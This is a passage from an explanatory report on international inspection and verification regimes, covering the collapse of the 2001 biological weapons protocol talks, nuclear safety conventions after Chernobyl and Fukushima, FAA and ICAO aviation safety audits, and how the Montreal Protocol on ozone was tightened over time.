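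Suppose a country has 5,000 relevant laboratories and factories, declares 50 of them, and receives five random visits a year. If one of the 5,000, picked at random, were a weapons laboratory, its chance of a visit would be one in 1,000 each year. The real chance would be lower, because a government would try to put its weapons work at a site it did not have to declare. Mahley added that most visits would take place in countries with large biological industries, which he considered the least likely to cheat.

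American officials considered the most extensive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information and would only increase the risk to legitimate secrets.

Some of those secrets concerned biodefence. The United States had the largest declared biodefence programme of any country in the talks, so it had the most to lose if inspectors or other governments learned about weaknesses in its protection. Mahley saw no good balance, because a cheating country could hide a weapons programme in any biodefence work that declarations left out, but declaring everything would expose too much.

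Companies also had secrets to protect. A factory's capacity can show rivals how large a market the company expects, and the layout of its equipment can reveal how it produces a drug more cheaply. Managers could cover equipment or refuse to answer inspectors' questions, but then they might look guilty. A competitor or hostile government could also make a false accusation, and the company might be able to disprove it only by revealing its secrets. Even a successful defence might come too late to prevent commercial damage.

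Mahley quoted another delegation that wanted to delete protections for commercial information because only "a few advanced countries" cared about it. American officials could reasonably doubt that such governments would protect a drug company's methods.

### How supporters answered

Pearson and colleagues argued that Mahley should have compared the protocol with the existing treaty, not with perfect verification. No inspection system produces complete information, but the treaty alone offered almost none. The protocol would have let inspectors question a state about an odd declaration and visit. Without it, other governments had to rely on press reports and intelligence, which could miss a real weapons program or suggest one that didn't exist.

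They also disputed the number of sites. The negotiators had tried to list only the most relevant laboratories, not every one that could make a weapon. Trial surveys suggested that Canada would declare 30 to 50 facilities, Italy about 40, and the five Nordic countries a total of 50. The declarations would contain no confidential commercial information, and random visits would be infrequent.

This answers the complaint about cost better than the complaint about cheating. Declaring 40 sites is manageable, but a determined government could still cheat at a site it hadn't declared. Supporters relied on the whole system to make cheating riskier. A random visit might not uncover a secret laboratory, but a defector's report or a strange outbreak could give inspectors a reason to go there.

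The United States had helped weaken the system. It had successfully argued that countries should declare fewer biodefence and production sites, then complained that the declarations would be incomplete. Ward explains that American agencies had been divided throughout the talks. Some wanted something close to the chemical treaty, while others wanted only limited declarations and a strong right to investigate suspected violations.

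Some Americans outside the administration thought an imperfect agreement was worth having. James Leonard, who testified at the same congressional hearing as Mahley (*The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2001), argued that completing the protocol would make the United States safer despite its clear flaws.

### Whether the talks would have failed anyway

In the days before Mahley spoke, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states supported using the chairman's text as the basis for a final decision. Pearson and his colleagues concluded from this that an agreement was within reach. Ward believes the talks would have failed anyway, and he has good evidence from that spring.

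In April and May 2001, Russia and China demanded that inspectors lose the right to investigate suspicious outbreaks. Pakistan wanted states to be able to refuse an investigation on national security grounds. Iran said there would be no protocol unless the dispute over trade restrictions was resolved. China, Pakistan, Iran and other governments then called for negotiators to set aside the chairman's text and return to the earlier draft, which was full of unresolved alternatives.

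The trade dispute mainly concerned the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinate their controls on exports useful for chemical and biological weapons. Iran, India, Pakistan and China wanted common rules to replace each country's own export decisions. Under their proposal, a government that refused an export might have to defend its decision before an expert panel, perhaps by revealing how it knew about a secret weapons programme. Western governments were unlikely to accept this.

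The July statements are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear. A state could accept the text as a "basis" and still demand large changes, and Mahley reported that one delegation was calling for an end to separate export controls the same week. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, some diplomats suspected others of backing the text to "score cheap points" before an expected American refusal. Rissanen (2001) reported in *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision* that Iran was among the harshest critics of that refusal.

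Ward is defending a delegation he helped to lead, and nobody can know whether Russia or Iran would have agreed in the end. But the United States spared them from having to choose, and they could blame it for the failure without accepting inspectors themselves.

### The anthrax letters

Within weeks, in September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. John Holum, who led the American delegation at the treaty's 1996 review conference, had warned members there not to "wait for tragedy", but the attack did not change American policy.

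The United States stood by its decision at the next review conference, which opened that November. Pearson, Dando and Sims accused the country of "compounding the error" in another paper, *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*. The negotiating group has not met since August 2001, although Ward notes that members never formally ended its mandate.

The letters were also a poor argument for this protocol. Its inspectors would have looked for weapons programmes run by states, but the attack seemed to be the work of a terrorist or a lone criminal. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, though he died before he could stand trial. Occasional visits to that laboratory probably wouldn't have revealed one employee's plans. The attack also made biodefence more important to the American government, which probably made officials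 even less willing to expose it to inspectors.

### The working group since 2022

Members did not put verification back on their agenda until 2022, when a review conference created a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group's seven topics include compliance and verification, and its mandate allows it to consider "possible legally-binding measures", according to the United Nations' *The eighth session of the Working Group* (2026).

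The group's draft report proposes two new bodies. One would advise members on developments in science and technology, and the other would help countries use biology for peaceful purposes and match them with donors. The draft would also expand the treaty's small support staff. None of these changes would give anyone the right to visit a laboratory. The draft proposes another working group, open to all members, to continue discussing verification.

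By the end of its August 2026 session, the group had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). However, all of the agreed passages remain provisional until members accept the whole report. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned references to legally binding verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that members were also still arguing about export controls.

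The American position is unclear. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his government would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance with the treaty, according to *The Invisible Inspectors* in the newsletter Malone News. Such a system might search scientific papers, equipment orders and genetic data for signs of weapons work. It could give governments a reason to suspect a laboratory, but they would still need permission to enter it.

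The working group was due to hold its last session from 7 to 11 December 2026 and to report to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process risked "imploding" without an agreement. Members banned the weapons more than fifty years ago, and if the group succeeds, they will have a better forum for discussing inspectors.

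### Technology, secrecy, consensus or powerful opponents

Biological weapons are harder to find than chemical ones. Ward points out that a few kilograms of a biological agent could sicken or kill many thousands of people, and that equipment in a single room could produce enough for a devastating attack. A government wouldn't need to keep a stockpile, because it could take over an ordinary factory and grow what it needed within days. Chemical weapons usually require much larger quantities, and their ingredients come from a limited number of recognisable factories.

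But the contrast is one of degree. Both treaties cover toxins such as ricin, and the chemical treaty also has gaps, because plants that make small quantities of listed chemicals don't have to declare them. The chemical treaty's inspectors missed much of what Syria was hiding, yet they have been useful. Technical difficulty explains why biological inspectors would find less, but not why the biological treaty has no inspectors, especially since the Clinton administration had accepted that verification would be imperfect and negotiated anyway.

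Commercial secrecy is a weaker explanation. Chemical companies also have valuable processes to protect, yet their governments agreed to inspections with rules for protecting confidential information. Biological companies may have more to fear, since a drug's value can depend on one strain of microbe or one production method. That would justify tighter limits on what inspectors may see or sample. The negotiators had already included such safeguards, and most countries with large drug industries were willing to accept the result.

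The consensus rule gave every opponent a veto, but the chemical treaty's negotiators reached agreement under the same rule. They too faced disputes over trade and inspections, and a compromise text from their chairman helped them finish. Supporters of the biological protocol could in principle have signed an agreement among themselves. In 1996, India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in a body that worked by consensus, so the treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote. That treaty has never taken effect because some of the states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

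The requirement for consensus has probably done more damage since 2001. In 2018, members of the chemical weapons treaty voted to let its staff identify who was responsible for chemical attacks, over the objections of Russia and Iran. The biological weapons treaty has no comparable staff and no body that decides such questions by vote, so one or two governments can delay even the creation of a scientific advisory committee.

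Opposition from powerful states is the explanation that best fits the history. The United States wanted a chemical weapons agreement and had proposed challenge inspections for it in 1984. But it blocked talks on biological inspections in 1991, was divided over them during the 1990s, and ended the negotiations in 2001. Its doubts about detection and secrecy mattered because no protocol was likely to work without American participation. The two superpowers also had large chemical stockpiles, and each wanted the other to destroy its own. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, however, and Russia would not fully account for what it had inherited from the Soviet Union.

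Russia and China share the blame with the United States. They tried to remove the protocol's power to investigate outbreaks, the part that best addressed incidents like Sverdlovsk. In 2026 Russia and Iran were still objecting to much weaker proposals. A change in US policy could restart negotiations, as it did in the 1990s, but it would not get inspectors into a Russian military laboratory.

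## How nuclear power plants and airlines were treated after accidents

In reactor safety and civil aviation, the main danger is an accident, which no government wants, so one might expect governments to resist inspection less than they do in arms control, where inspectors look for cheating. In aviation, governments eventually agreed that every member of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, must let auditors examine how it supervises its airlines. Countries with nuclear power plants have accepted no equivalent duty for reactor safety, even after the disasters at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The IAEA's safeguards inspectors visit many of these plants, but they look for missing nuclear material and do not check whether a reactor is safe.

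### Chernobyl and the duty to report an accident

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout. No general treaty required it to warn anyone.

Five months later, a special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted two conventions. The first, on early notification, took effect on 27 October 1986, 31 days after its adoption. Its text, in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), required the consent of only three states and let a government consent simply by signing. The convention has 136 parties, four of them international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

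The convention requires a state to "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any country that may be affected about the nature, time and place of an accident. The state must then promptly supply what it knows about the cause, the radioactive material released, the weather carrying it and the measures taken to protect people. Each party must also keep a contact point available at all hours.

These duties apply when radioactive material has escaped or is likely to, and enough may cross a border to affect another country's safety. They cover all reactors, fuel plants, waste stores, transport and radioactive power sources in spacecraft. They do not cover nuclear weapons, though a state may voluntarily report accidents outside these categories. The government responsible makes the first judgement about whether a release is serious enough to report, and nobody has the right to inspect the site.

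Neighbouring countries can still do some checking by measuring radiation on their own territory, as Sweden did. The convention encourages this. A country without nuclear activities can ask the IAEA to study how to set up a monitoring system if it borders a nuclear state that has not joined. A government that hides a large release therefore runs a real risk of being found out, even without inspectors.

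The second convention, on assistance, took effect in February 1987. A country that suffers an accident can ask for help, and other parties tell the IAEA which experts and equipment they could provide. They must answer a request quickly but can refuse it.

Governments could accept both conventions quickly because the agreements required very little before an accident. Neither one made companies change their reactors or officials open plants to foreigners. The Soviet Union, whose silence had caused the problem, signed both.

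### Reports and peer review

Governments took much longer to agree on rules for the reactors themselves. They adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. By 2015 it had 77 parties, including every country with nuclear power plants except Iran (Hibbs 2015, *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*). The Convention legally binds its parties to uphold a high level of safety and oversight, but it sets no specific technical limits. The IAEA's detailed safety standards are voluntary.

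Every three years each party writes a report on how it manages nuclear safety, and the other parties criticise it at a review meeting. A government that hears the same concern from many of them knows it may need to change something. If a country reports that its coastal plant is protected against floods, other regulators can ask how high the sea wall is and why the owner chose that height. But they can't send someone to measure the wall or read the owner's internal studies of past tsunamis, so they can spot a weak argument more easily than a fact the report left out.

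Japan reported in 2010 that it had implemented the Convention. The following March, an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Hibbs writes that, in retrospect, Japan does not appear to have followed the Convention's rules on independent regulators and on where to build plants. The Convention already covered the general problems that led to the disaster, but the other parties could not make Japan fix them.

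Hibbs thinks peer review may still have raised governments' ambitions elsewhere, but he accepts that nobody can really measure its success. Much of the discussion is confidential, which makes the effect even harder to judge.

### Fukushima and the Swiss amendment

The Fukushima accident forced more than 160,000 people to leave nearby towns (The Japan Times, 2015). Governments acted fairly quickly at home. By February 2015, nearly all the parties with nuclear power plants had reassessed the plants' safety or promised to, according to Rafael Grossi, the Argentine ambassador who chaired the later talks. The reassessments examined whether a plant could survive extreme events, including several failures at once and a long loss of support systems such as electrical power.

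Ministers from IAEA member states met in June 2011, and in September all members endorsed an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety. The plan encouraged countries to invite IAEA expert teams to review their plants and regulators, but did not require them to.

Right after the accident, Russia and Switzerland proposed making the IAEA's reviews and safety standards compulsory, and the IAEA put forward similar ideas. China, India and the United States rejected these proposals as an intrusion on their sovereignty.

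In December 2013 Switzerland proposed a narrower change, a short amendment to the Convention's article on reactor design and construction that would not have created any inspectors. In February 2015 the parties adopted the non-binding Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) contains both texts, and the table compares them.

| Subject | Swiss amendment | Vienna Declaration |
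|---|---|---|
| New plants | Prevent accidents and, if one happens, avoid releases that contaminate land for a long time | Much the same aim |
| Existing plants | Apply the same objectives in order to find and make "appropriate" improvements | Carry out regular safety assessments and make improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable" |
| Legal force | Binding on states that ratify it | Principles to guide governments "as appropriate" |
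| Checking | The Convention's existing reports and peer review | The same, but national reports must cover the new principles |

In spring 2014, Switzerland had the support of the two-thirds of voting parties needed to call a special conference. The Convention lets a two-thirds majority adopt an amendment, but the group preparing the conference decided that the conference should work by consensus, which gave every opponent a veto. Grossi defended the decision by warning that a divided conference could leave the world with a "two speed" safety regime.

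Even if the amendment had won a vote, Hibbs notes, three-quarters of the parties, or 58 of the 77, would then have had to ratify it. He gives the example of a 2005 amendment to the treaty on protecting nuclear material from theft. Ten years later, that amendment was still not in force. It took effect in 2016.

### Who opposed the amendment, and why

The United States was the most important opponent. It had many old reactors, and it argued that bringing them up to modern standards would be too expensive and sometimes impossible, so their owners would have to close them. The Swiss text called only for "appropriate" improvements at existing plants, which might have left room for exceptions. But the parties would have decided the rule's specific requirements only after adopting it, so American officials had some reason to worry.

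European governments, most of which supported the amendment, had for years forced plant owners to keep upgrading. The owners could afford this because their electricity markets were highly regulated and had little competition. American owners faced more competition, and their regulators had preferred cheaper changes that both the regulators and the industry considered effective. Even in Europe, nuclear companies feared that governments would ignore the differences between old and new designs.

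Russia also tried to block the amendment, according to anonymous diplomats quoted by Swissinfo. It cooperated with the United States on this despite their bitter dispute over Ukraine. Russia exported more reactors than any other country, and the United States generated the most nuclear power. Russia's position is surprising because it had asked for compulsory IAEA reviews in 2011.

Commercial rivalry may help explain the change. In a severe accident, the American AP1000 reactor is designed to hold the molten core inside the reactor vessel, while French and Russian models catch it outside. Manufacturers using one method could have lost foreign sales if a detailed rule favoured the other. They urged their governments to prevent this, and Hibbs thinks their concerns may have affected how important nuclear countries responded.

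Opponents also argued that ratification of the amendment would stall in national parliaments. They had a point, since the Declaration applied immediately and covered the United States, which would probably never have ratified the amendment. But the argument was convenient for a government that could have sped up ratification by supporting the amendment.

Switzerland's chief nuclear regulator, Hans Wanner, called the outcome a success for nuclear safety worldwide in an announcement by his agency, ENSI, *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. But Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* quotes him as regretting that, without the support of the major nuclear countries, the goal had not been achieved. The second judgement seems closer to the truth. The Declaration kept the Swiss ideas, and governments now had to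 report on them, but as France's regulator said, their legal obligations were no stronger.

### American ratings of foreign airline regulators

Civil aviation already had detailed international standards. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets rules on matters such as pilots' licences and aircraft maintenance, and each government enforces them on its own airlines. For about fifty years, ICAO had no way to check whether governments were doing this. A passenger who boarded a foreign airliner in New York had to rely on a regulator in another country to make sure the airline met the standards.

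In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, New York, killing 73 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then began to design a programme for assessing foreign regulators, according to an FAA order. Its inspectors visited 12 countries in a trial, and the programme formally began in August 1992.

The FAA could visit a foreign regulator with its consent, and the US government could refuse or limit flights by that country's airlines if the regulator did not meet ICAO's standards. This did not require a new treaty, because the Chicago Convention already bars airlines from running scheduled flights into another country without that country's permission.

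By September 1994 the FAA had assessed more than 30 foreign regulators and found two-thirds of them deficient in some way, according to its *Public Disclosure of the Results of Foreign Civil Aviation Authority Assessments* (1994). Many improved after talks with the Americans, but several still did not comply. The FAA then decided to publish its ratings in three categories. Airlines from countries in the lowest category could not fly to the United States.

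Since 2000, countries have been placed in either Category 1, if they meet ICAO's standards, or Category 2, if they do not. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add any, and airlines that do not yet fly there cannot start. Neither group can begin codeshares, in which an American airline sells seats on a foreign airline's flight under the American airline's flight number.

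These restrictions can be expensive. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and the head of Mexico's air transport chamber later estimated that this had cost the country's airlines more than a billion dollars (Skift, 2023). Aeromexico could not use newly delivered planes on American routes, and Volaris had to postpone new American routes. A commentator in Courthouse News estimated that Mexican airlines' share of the US-Mexico market fell from about 35% to between 16% and 18%.

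Both estimates come from people who have a stake in the Mexican industry or sympathize with it. The damage was less obvious at first. Airlines kept their existing flights, and Mexico Business News' *Air Safety Rating Downgrade Less Damaging Than Expected* reported a smaller impact than the industry had predicted. The losses probably grew as travel recovered from the pandemic, because American airlines could add flights and Mexican ones could not. Mexico regained Category 1 in September 2023.

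American airlines can profit when the FAA downgrades another country, and the commentator in Courthouse News claimed that this was the real purpose of Mexico's downgrade. He may be wrong about the motive, but a rating is easier to dispute when the government that issues it has its own airlines to protect. The FAA has also downgraded close allies. The Jerusalem Post's *FAA lowers Israels aviation safety standard rating to 2* reported that the FAA put Israel in Category 2 in 2008, which stopped Israeli airlines from starting new services to the United States, and that Israel began working with the FAA on a plan to correct the problems.

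### From voluntary assessments to compulsory audits

In 1995 some governments complained that ICAO could not ensure that its members supervised their airlines. ICAO responded with a voluntary programme, described in its *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits*. Donor countries paid for it, and assessors visited only countries whose governments agreed. They looked at pilots' licences, flight operations and the condition of aircraft, the areas that most affect other countries when an airline flies abroad.

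ICAO carried out 67 of these assessments within two years and found that poor supervision was a worldwide problem. In 1997 it shared the results with the heads of national aviation authorities, who recommended compulsory audits. ICAO's Assembly of member states approved and funded the audits in 1998. They began on 1 January 1999, and the first round was meant to cover every member within three years.

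ICAO's members created the audits without amending the Chicago Convention. Each government still had to consent by signing a memorandum with ICAO, but the wording was standard and no government could bargain for a weaker audit. Britain had bargained this way over nuclear inspection, reserving the right to remove facilities from it.

The American ratings probably made ICAO's audits more attractive. A country that would be judged anyway had good reason to prefer an international body that asked every country, including the United States, the same questions. ICAO's history credits the results of the voluntary assessments and does not mention the American programme, so it is hard to say how much difference the ratings made.

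ICAO also published more of its results over time.

| Period | Who could see the results |
|---|---|
| Voluntary assessments, from 1995 | Only the country assessed |
| From 1999 | All members could see a summary |
| After a decision in 2004 | All members could see the full report, and the public a summary |
| After a decision in 2007 | All members could see any unresolved "significant safety concern" immediately |
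| After a decision in 2010 | ICAO was to find a way to make these concerns public |

By mid-2008 every member had agreed to put its results on a public website, though some might publish only a one-page chart, according to AeroSafety World (2008). Because publication increased in steps, governments had time to fix the worst problems before outsiders could read about them.

From 2005 to 2010 ICAO carried out about 40 audits a year and aimed to visit every member at least once. In 2013 it fully replaced this fixed cycle with continuous monitoring. Governments now update their information online between visits, and ICAO chooses where to go next based on earlier results, air traffic volume and progress on known problems. It can also demand specific information from a government at any time, and can record a late or incomplete answer as a failure.

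### One audit from start to finish

ICAO publishes its audit plans in June and updates them in January, so a country's aviation authority usually has months of notice before an audit. The authority fills in information online, which ICAO uses to decide how many auditors to send and for how long. Many of the auditors are specialists lent by other governments.

The auditors work through a standard list of questions, skipping any that do not apply. The edition used until mid-2025 had 790 questions. The auditors might ask whether the law lets government inspectors enter an airline's hangars, then ask for records of recent inspections. The authority must prove it meets each requirement, and if it cannot, the auditors record a finding.

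The country's score is the percentage of applicable questions that it answers satisfactorily. If 700 questions apply and the country answers 490 satisfactorily, it scores 70% and has 210 findings to correct. It then draws up a corrective action plan and reports its progress. ICAO can check a new law or regulation from its headquarters, but it may send another team to see whether inspectors are doing their jobs. A finding stays open until ICAO has verified the correction.

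The most serious result is a significant safety concern, which ICAO issues if the authority lets an airline or airport keep operating below minimum standards and this creates an immediate risk. ICAO says it gives the technical details to all its members, which can take whatever action they think necessary, but it does not ground planes itself.

Other governments can use the findings to restrict flights. According to the Federal Register (2022), poor ICAO results are one factor the FAA considers when choosing which countries to reassess. An FAA assessment usually includes a visit of about a week, a written report and a final discussion in which the country can show what it has corrected. Failing any one of eight areas, such as staff training or resolving safety problems, is enough for a Category 2 rating. Since 2022 the FAA has given each downgraded country a corrective action plan and agreed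 on a timetable with that country.

ICAO's auditors examine governments rather than airlines, so they have little need to see commercial secrets. This makes the audits less threatening than inspections of chemical plants or drug companies. But because the auditors don't examine airlines, a country can pass an audit and still have an unsafe airline.

The audits are also not fully compulsory in practice. By January 2025, 26 years after the programme began, ICAO had carried out audit activities in 187 of its 193 members, which together supervise 99% of international air traffic. It had not reached the other six. Governments postponed ten planned visits between 2022 and 2024, and ICAO could do little except urge them to cooperate.

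### Whether the audits improved safety

Among 159 countries with comparable data, the average audit score rose slowly, from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. By 2024, 86 countries scored 75% or more (ICAO, 2025).

Governments improved most at things they could show on paper or achieve by hiring and training. The average score for qualified technical staff rose by almost 15 percentage points in those ten years, while the score for resolving known safety problems rose by only 2 points, to 57%. In West and Central Africa, governments averaged 83% for their basic aviation laws in 2024 but 36% for resolving safety problems. Passengers benefit from better laws only if officials use them to stop unsafe planes from flying.

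The American ratings seem to show a larger improvement, but some of it may come from weak regulators dropping off the list. Two-thirds of regulators had deficiencies when the FAA first assessed them, and by 2022, 90% of rated countries were in Category 1. The FAA presents this change as broad evidence that its programme works. However, the two figures do not cover the same countries, and since 2013 the FAA has removed countries that have gone a long time without flights to the United States or significant contact with the FAA.

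It is harder to establish whether any of this prevented crashes. ICAO found that countries with higher audit scores tended to have lower accident rates, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Richer countries can usually afford both better regulators and newer aircraft, so the correlation does not prove that audits made the difference. ICAO has also compared the falling number of fatal accidents since 1975 with the number projected if the accident rate had stayed constant. That comparison has the same weakness, because aircraft, navigation equipment and pilot training all improved over the period.

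The audits probably had some effect, because they identified specific failures and governments corrected many of them. But the evidence that audits and ratings improved supervision is much stronger than the evidence that they saved a particular number of lives.

### Why aviation got auditors and reactors did not

The United States was willing to lead on inspection in aviation but obstructed it in nuclear power, and the costs explain much of the difference. When the FAA rated foreign regulators, foreign airlines bore the cost of any failure, while American passengers were safer and American airlines faced less competition. Under the Swiss amendment, American companies would have had to upgrade or close old reactors.

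The FAA had leverage because it could limit access to a valuable market. Some proposed AI agreements would also use market access this way. A government could refuse an American assessment, but its airlines would lose the chance to expand in the United States, so they had a strong reason to press it for reform. Nuclear power stations mostly sell their electricity at home, so a country that ignores criticism at a review meeting loses no foreign customers. Exporting countries could in principle refuse to sell reactors or fuel to a country with poor safety rules, but Russia and the United States, two of the most important suppliers, did not even want the rules.

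Publishing the ratings increased the pressure in aviation, because a traveller or an airline executive can understand a Category 2 rating without reading an audit. The reactor reviews depend on embarrassing governments into making improvements, but they keep many of the embarrassing discussions confidential. The Vienna Declaration asked governments to report more, but it produced nothing as simple as a public rating.

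ICAO's auditors also had detailed standards, which the FAA treats as presumptively binding on every member. The IAEA's reactor standards are just as detailed but voluntary, so a plant's failure to meet them would not necessarily be a breach. Governments would have had to agree on binding standards as well as inspection.

Air accidents happened often and in many countries, and ICAO says that a rising number of them in the late 1980s and 1990s prompted its audit programme. ICAO's 67 voluntary assessments then showed that the weaknesses were widespread. After Fukushima, a government could more easily believe that its own reactors were different. The scale of the accidents does not explain the result, because Chernobyl and Fukushima were far bigger disasters than the crash on Long Island.

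American pressure also has limits. It has little effect on a country whose airlines do not want to fly to the United States, and the FAA now drops such countries from its list after two years without relevant contact. ICAO can still audit them, but it has no comparable penalty. Other governments would also find it hard to put the same pressure on the United States. ICAO audits American regulators too, but a government that banned American airlines after a bad result would risk losing its own airlines' access to the American market.

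## How the ozone treaty was built to be strengthened

The ozone agreements have no inspectors, and the first one did not limit any chemical. Governments have still tightened them repeatedly since 1985, mostly through procedures they wrote into the treaty at the start. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, destroy this ozone.

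### From research to a phase-out

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty that committed them to cooperate on monitoring and research and to exchange data, but not to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. In May, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone layer above their Antarctic station had become about a third thinner in spring than it had been in earlier decades. Newspapers soon called this the ozone hole.

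Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, a year before the Vienna Convention took effect (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, 1990). The United States wanted to eliminate nearly all CFCs, while the European Community wanted little more than a freeze. They compromised on a 50% cut.

| Meeting | Main limits for developed countries | What else governments agreed |
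|---|---|---|
| Vienna, 1985 | None | Research, monitoring and exchange of data |
| Montreal, 1987 | Five CFCs down to 50% of 1986 levels by the end of the 1990s; a freeze on three halons, used in fire extinguishers | Scheduled reviews, adjustments by vote, trade restrictions |
| London, 1990 | No more of these CFCs and halons by 2000, with minor exceptions | Limits on ten more CFCs and two solvents; a fund for developing countries |
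| Copenhagen, 1992 | CFCs to end by 1996 and halons by 1994 | Limits on methyl bromide, a pesticide, and on HCFCs, a milder substitute for CFCs; a non-compliance procedure |
| Kigali, 2016 | HFCs, a later group of substitutes, down 85% by 2036 in most of these countries | Slower cuts in HFCs for developing countries |

The original 1987 *Montreal Protocol* let a country exceed its production limit by up to 15% of its 1986 output, for example to supply developing countries. But the 50% cut would happen automatically unless a two-thirds majority voted to stop it.

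Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN Environment Programme at the time, later called Montreal a "start and strengthen" agreement, according to The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here* (2026). Countries have since phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals the treaty bans. Under current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. The ozone hole still varies from year to year with the weather, and in 2026 an unusually strong polar vortex made it the largest in a decade. But scientists quoted in ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) estimate it could have been one to two million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000.

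### What scientists knew in 1987

The first cuts in CFCs were based on a prediction of harm. Chemists had shown in the 1970s how chlorine from CFCs could destroy ozone, measurements showed CFCs building up in the air, and doctors knew that ultraviolet light causes skin cancer. Because the harm was still a prediction, the Vienna Convention's preamble mentions only a "potentially harmful impact" on health and the environment.

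Nobody had shown that more ultraviolet light was reaching populated areas, or traced a case of skin cancer to CFCs. Scientists had not agreed that ozone was declining worldwide. The thinning over Antarctica was real, but computer models had not predicted it, and researchers still disagreed about whether chlorine or changing winds had caused it. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that delegates never discussed the Antarctic hole during the talks. But the hole was in the news throughout, and it probably made the danger easier to believe in.

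Scientists announced stronger evidence two weeks after the signing. Research aircraft had flown into the hole in August and September 1987, and the first results showed that ozone was lowest where chlorine compounds were highest. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere. The hole was a warning shot because it revealed a global danger above a continent where almost nobody lives. Governments accepted the first limits before they knew what caused the hole. After they knew, they accepted much stricter limits in 1990 and 1992.

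### How a limit gets tighter

The Protocol requires expert reviews of the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years, so governments reconsider the limits regularly, without needing a disaster to prompt them. Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol* requires any proposed adjustment to reach the parties at least six months before they meet. In practice they have adopted adjustments by consensus, though the possibility of being outvoted probably makes holdouts more willing to compromise.

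HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, shows how an adjustment works. HCFCs destroy much less ozone than CFCs, so companies adopted them as substitutes. In 1992 the parties agreed to cap HCFCs. From 1996, a developed country's HCFC consumption could not exceed its 1989 level plus 3.1% of its 1989 CFC consumption. The treaty weights each tonne by how much ozone the chemical can destroy.

After the next round of expert reviews, the parties agreed in Vienna on 7 December 1995 to lower the 3.1% figure in the HCFC limit to 2.8%. The *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* cites those reviews as the basis for the change. The UN Secretary-General notified governments in February 1996, and the new figure took effect for all parties on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). However, the HCFC limit did not apply to states that had not ratified the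 1992 amendment.

Suppose a country consumed 100,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs and 4,000 of HCFCs in 1989. Its HCFC limit would have fallen from 7,100 weighted tonnes to 6,800. The treaty counts a tonne of HCFC-22 as 0.055 weighted tonnes, so that cut of 300 weighted tonnes equals about 5,450 actual tonnes of the refrigerant. This was a modest change, but in 2007 the parties used the same procedure to move the HCFC phase-out up to 2020 in developed countries and 2030 in developing ones. Developing countries may still use a small amount until 2040 to service old equipment.

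Adding a new chemical takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The London adjustments, agreed on 29 June 1990, took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment from the same meeting did not take effect until August 1992. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed limits on HFCs in 2009, and the other parties took seven years to agree, according to The Indian Express's *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026).

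The voting rule also changed. In 1987, the two-thirds majority had to include countries that together made up at least half of the parties' consumption, which favoured the largest users. According to UNEP's text, the London Amendment replaced that condition with the present double majority. This gave developing countries more control over future limits at the same meeting that promised them money.

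### Trade, money and non-compliance

The Protocol bars its parties from trading controlled chemicals, and some products containing them, with countries that have not joined. A country outside the treaty could make unlimited CFCs but could not sell them to members, and its refrigerator makers would lose customers in member countries. The ban also discouraged companies from moving CFC factories to countries without limits. A country can avoid the ban without joining if it proves that it already meets the treaty's limits.

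American airline ratings also use market access as leverage, but a single government makes the judgement. The ozone restrictions apply the same rule in every member country, and they became harder to escape as more countries joined. In 1997 the parties also banned trade in methyl bromide with countries that had not ratified the 1992 amendment, which gave members a reason to accept later additions. The corresponding ban for HFCs does not begin until 2033. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Iran, Iraq, Qatar and Ukraine were among those that had not.

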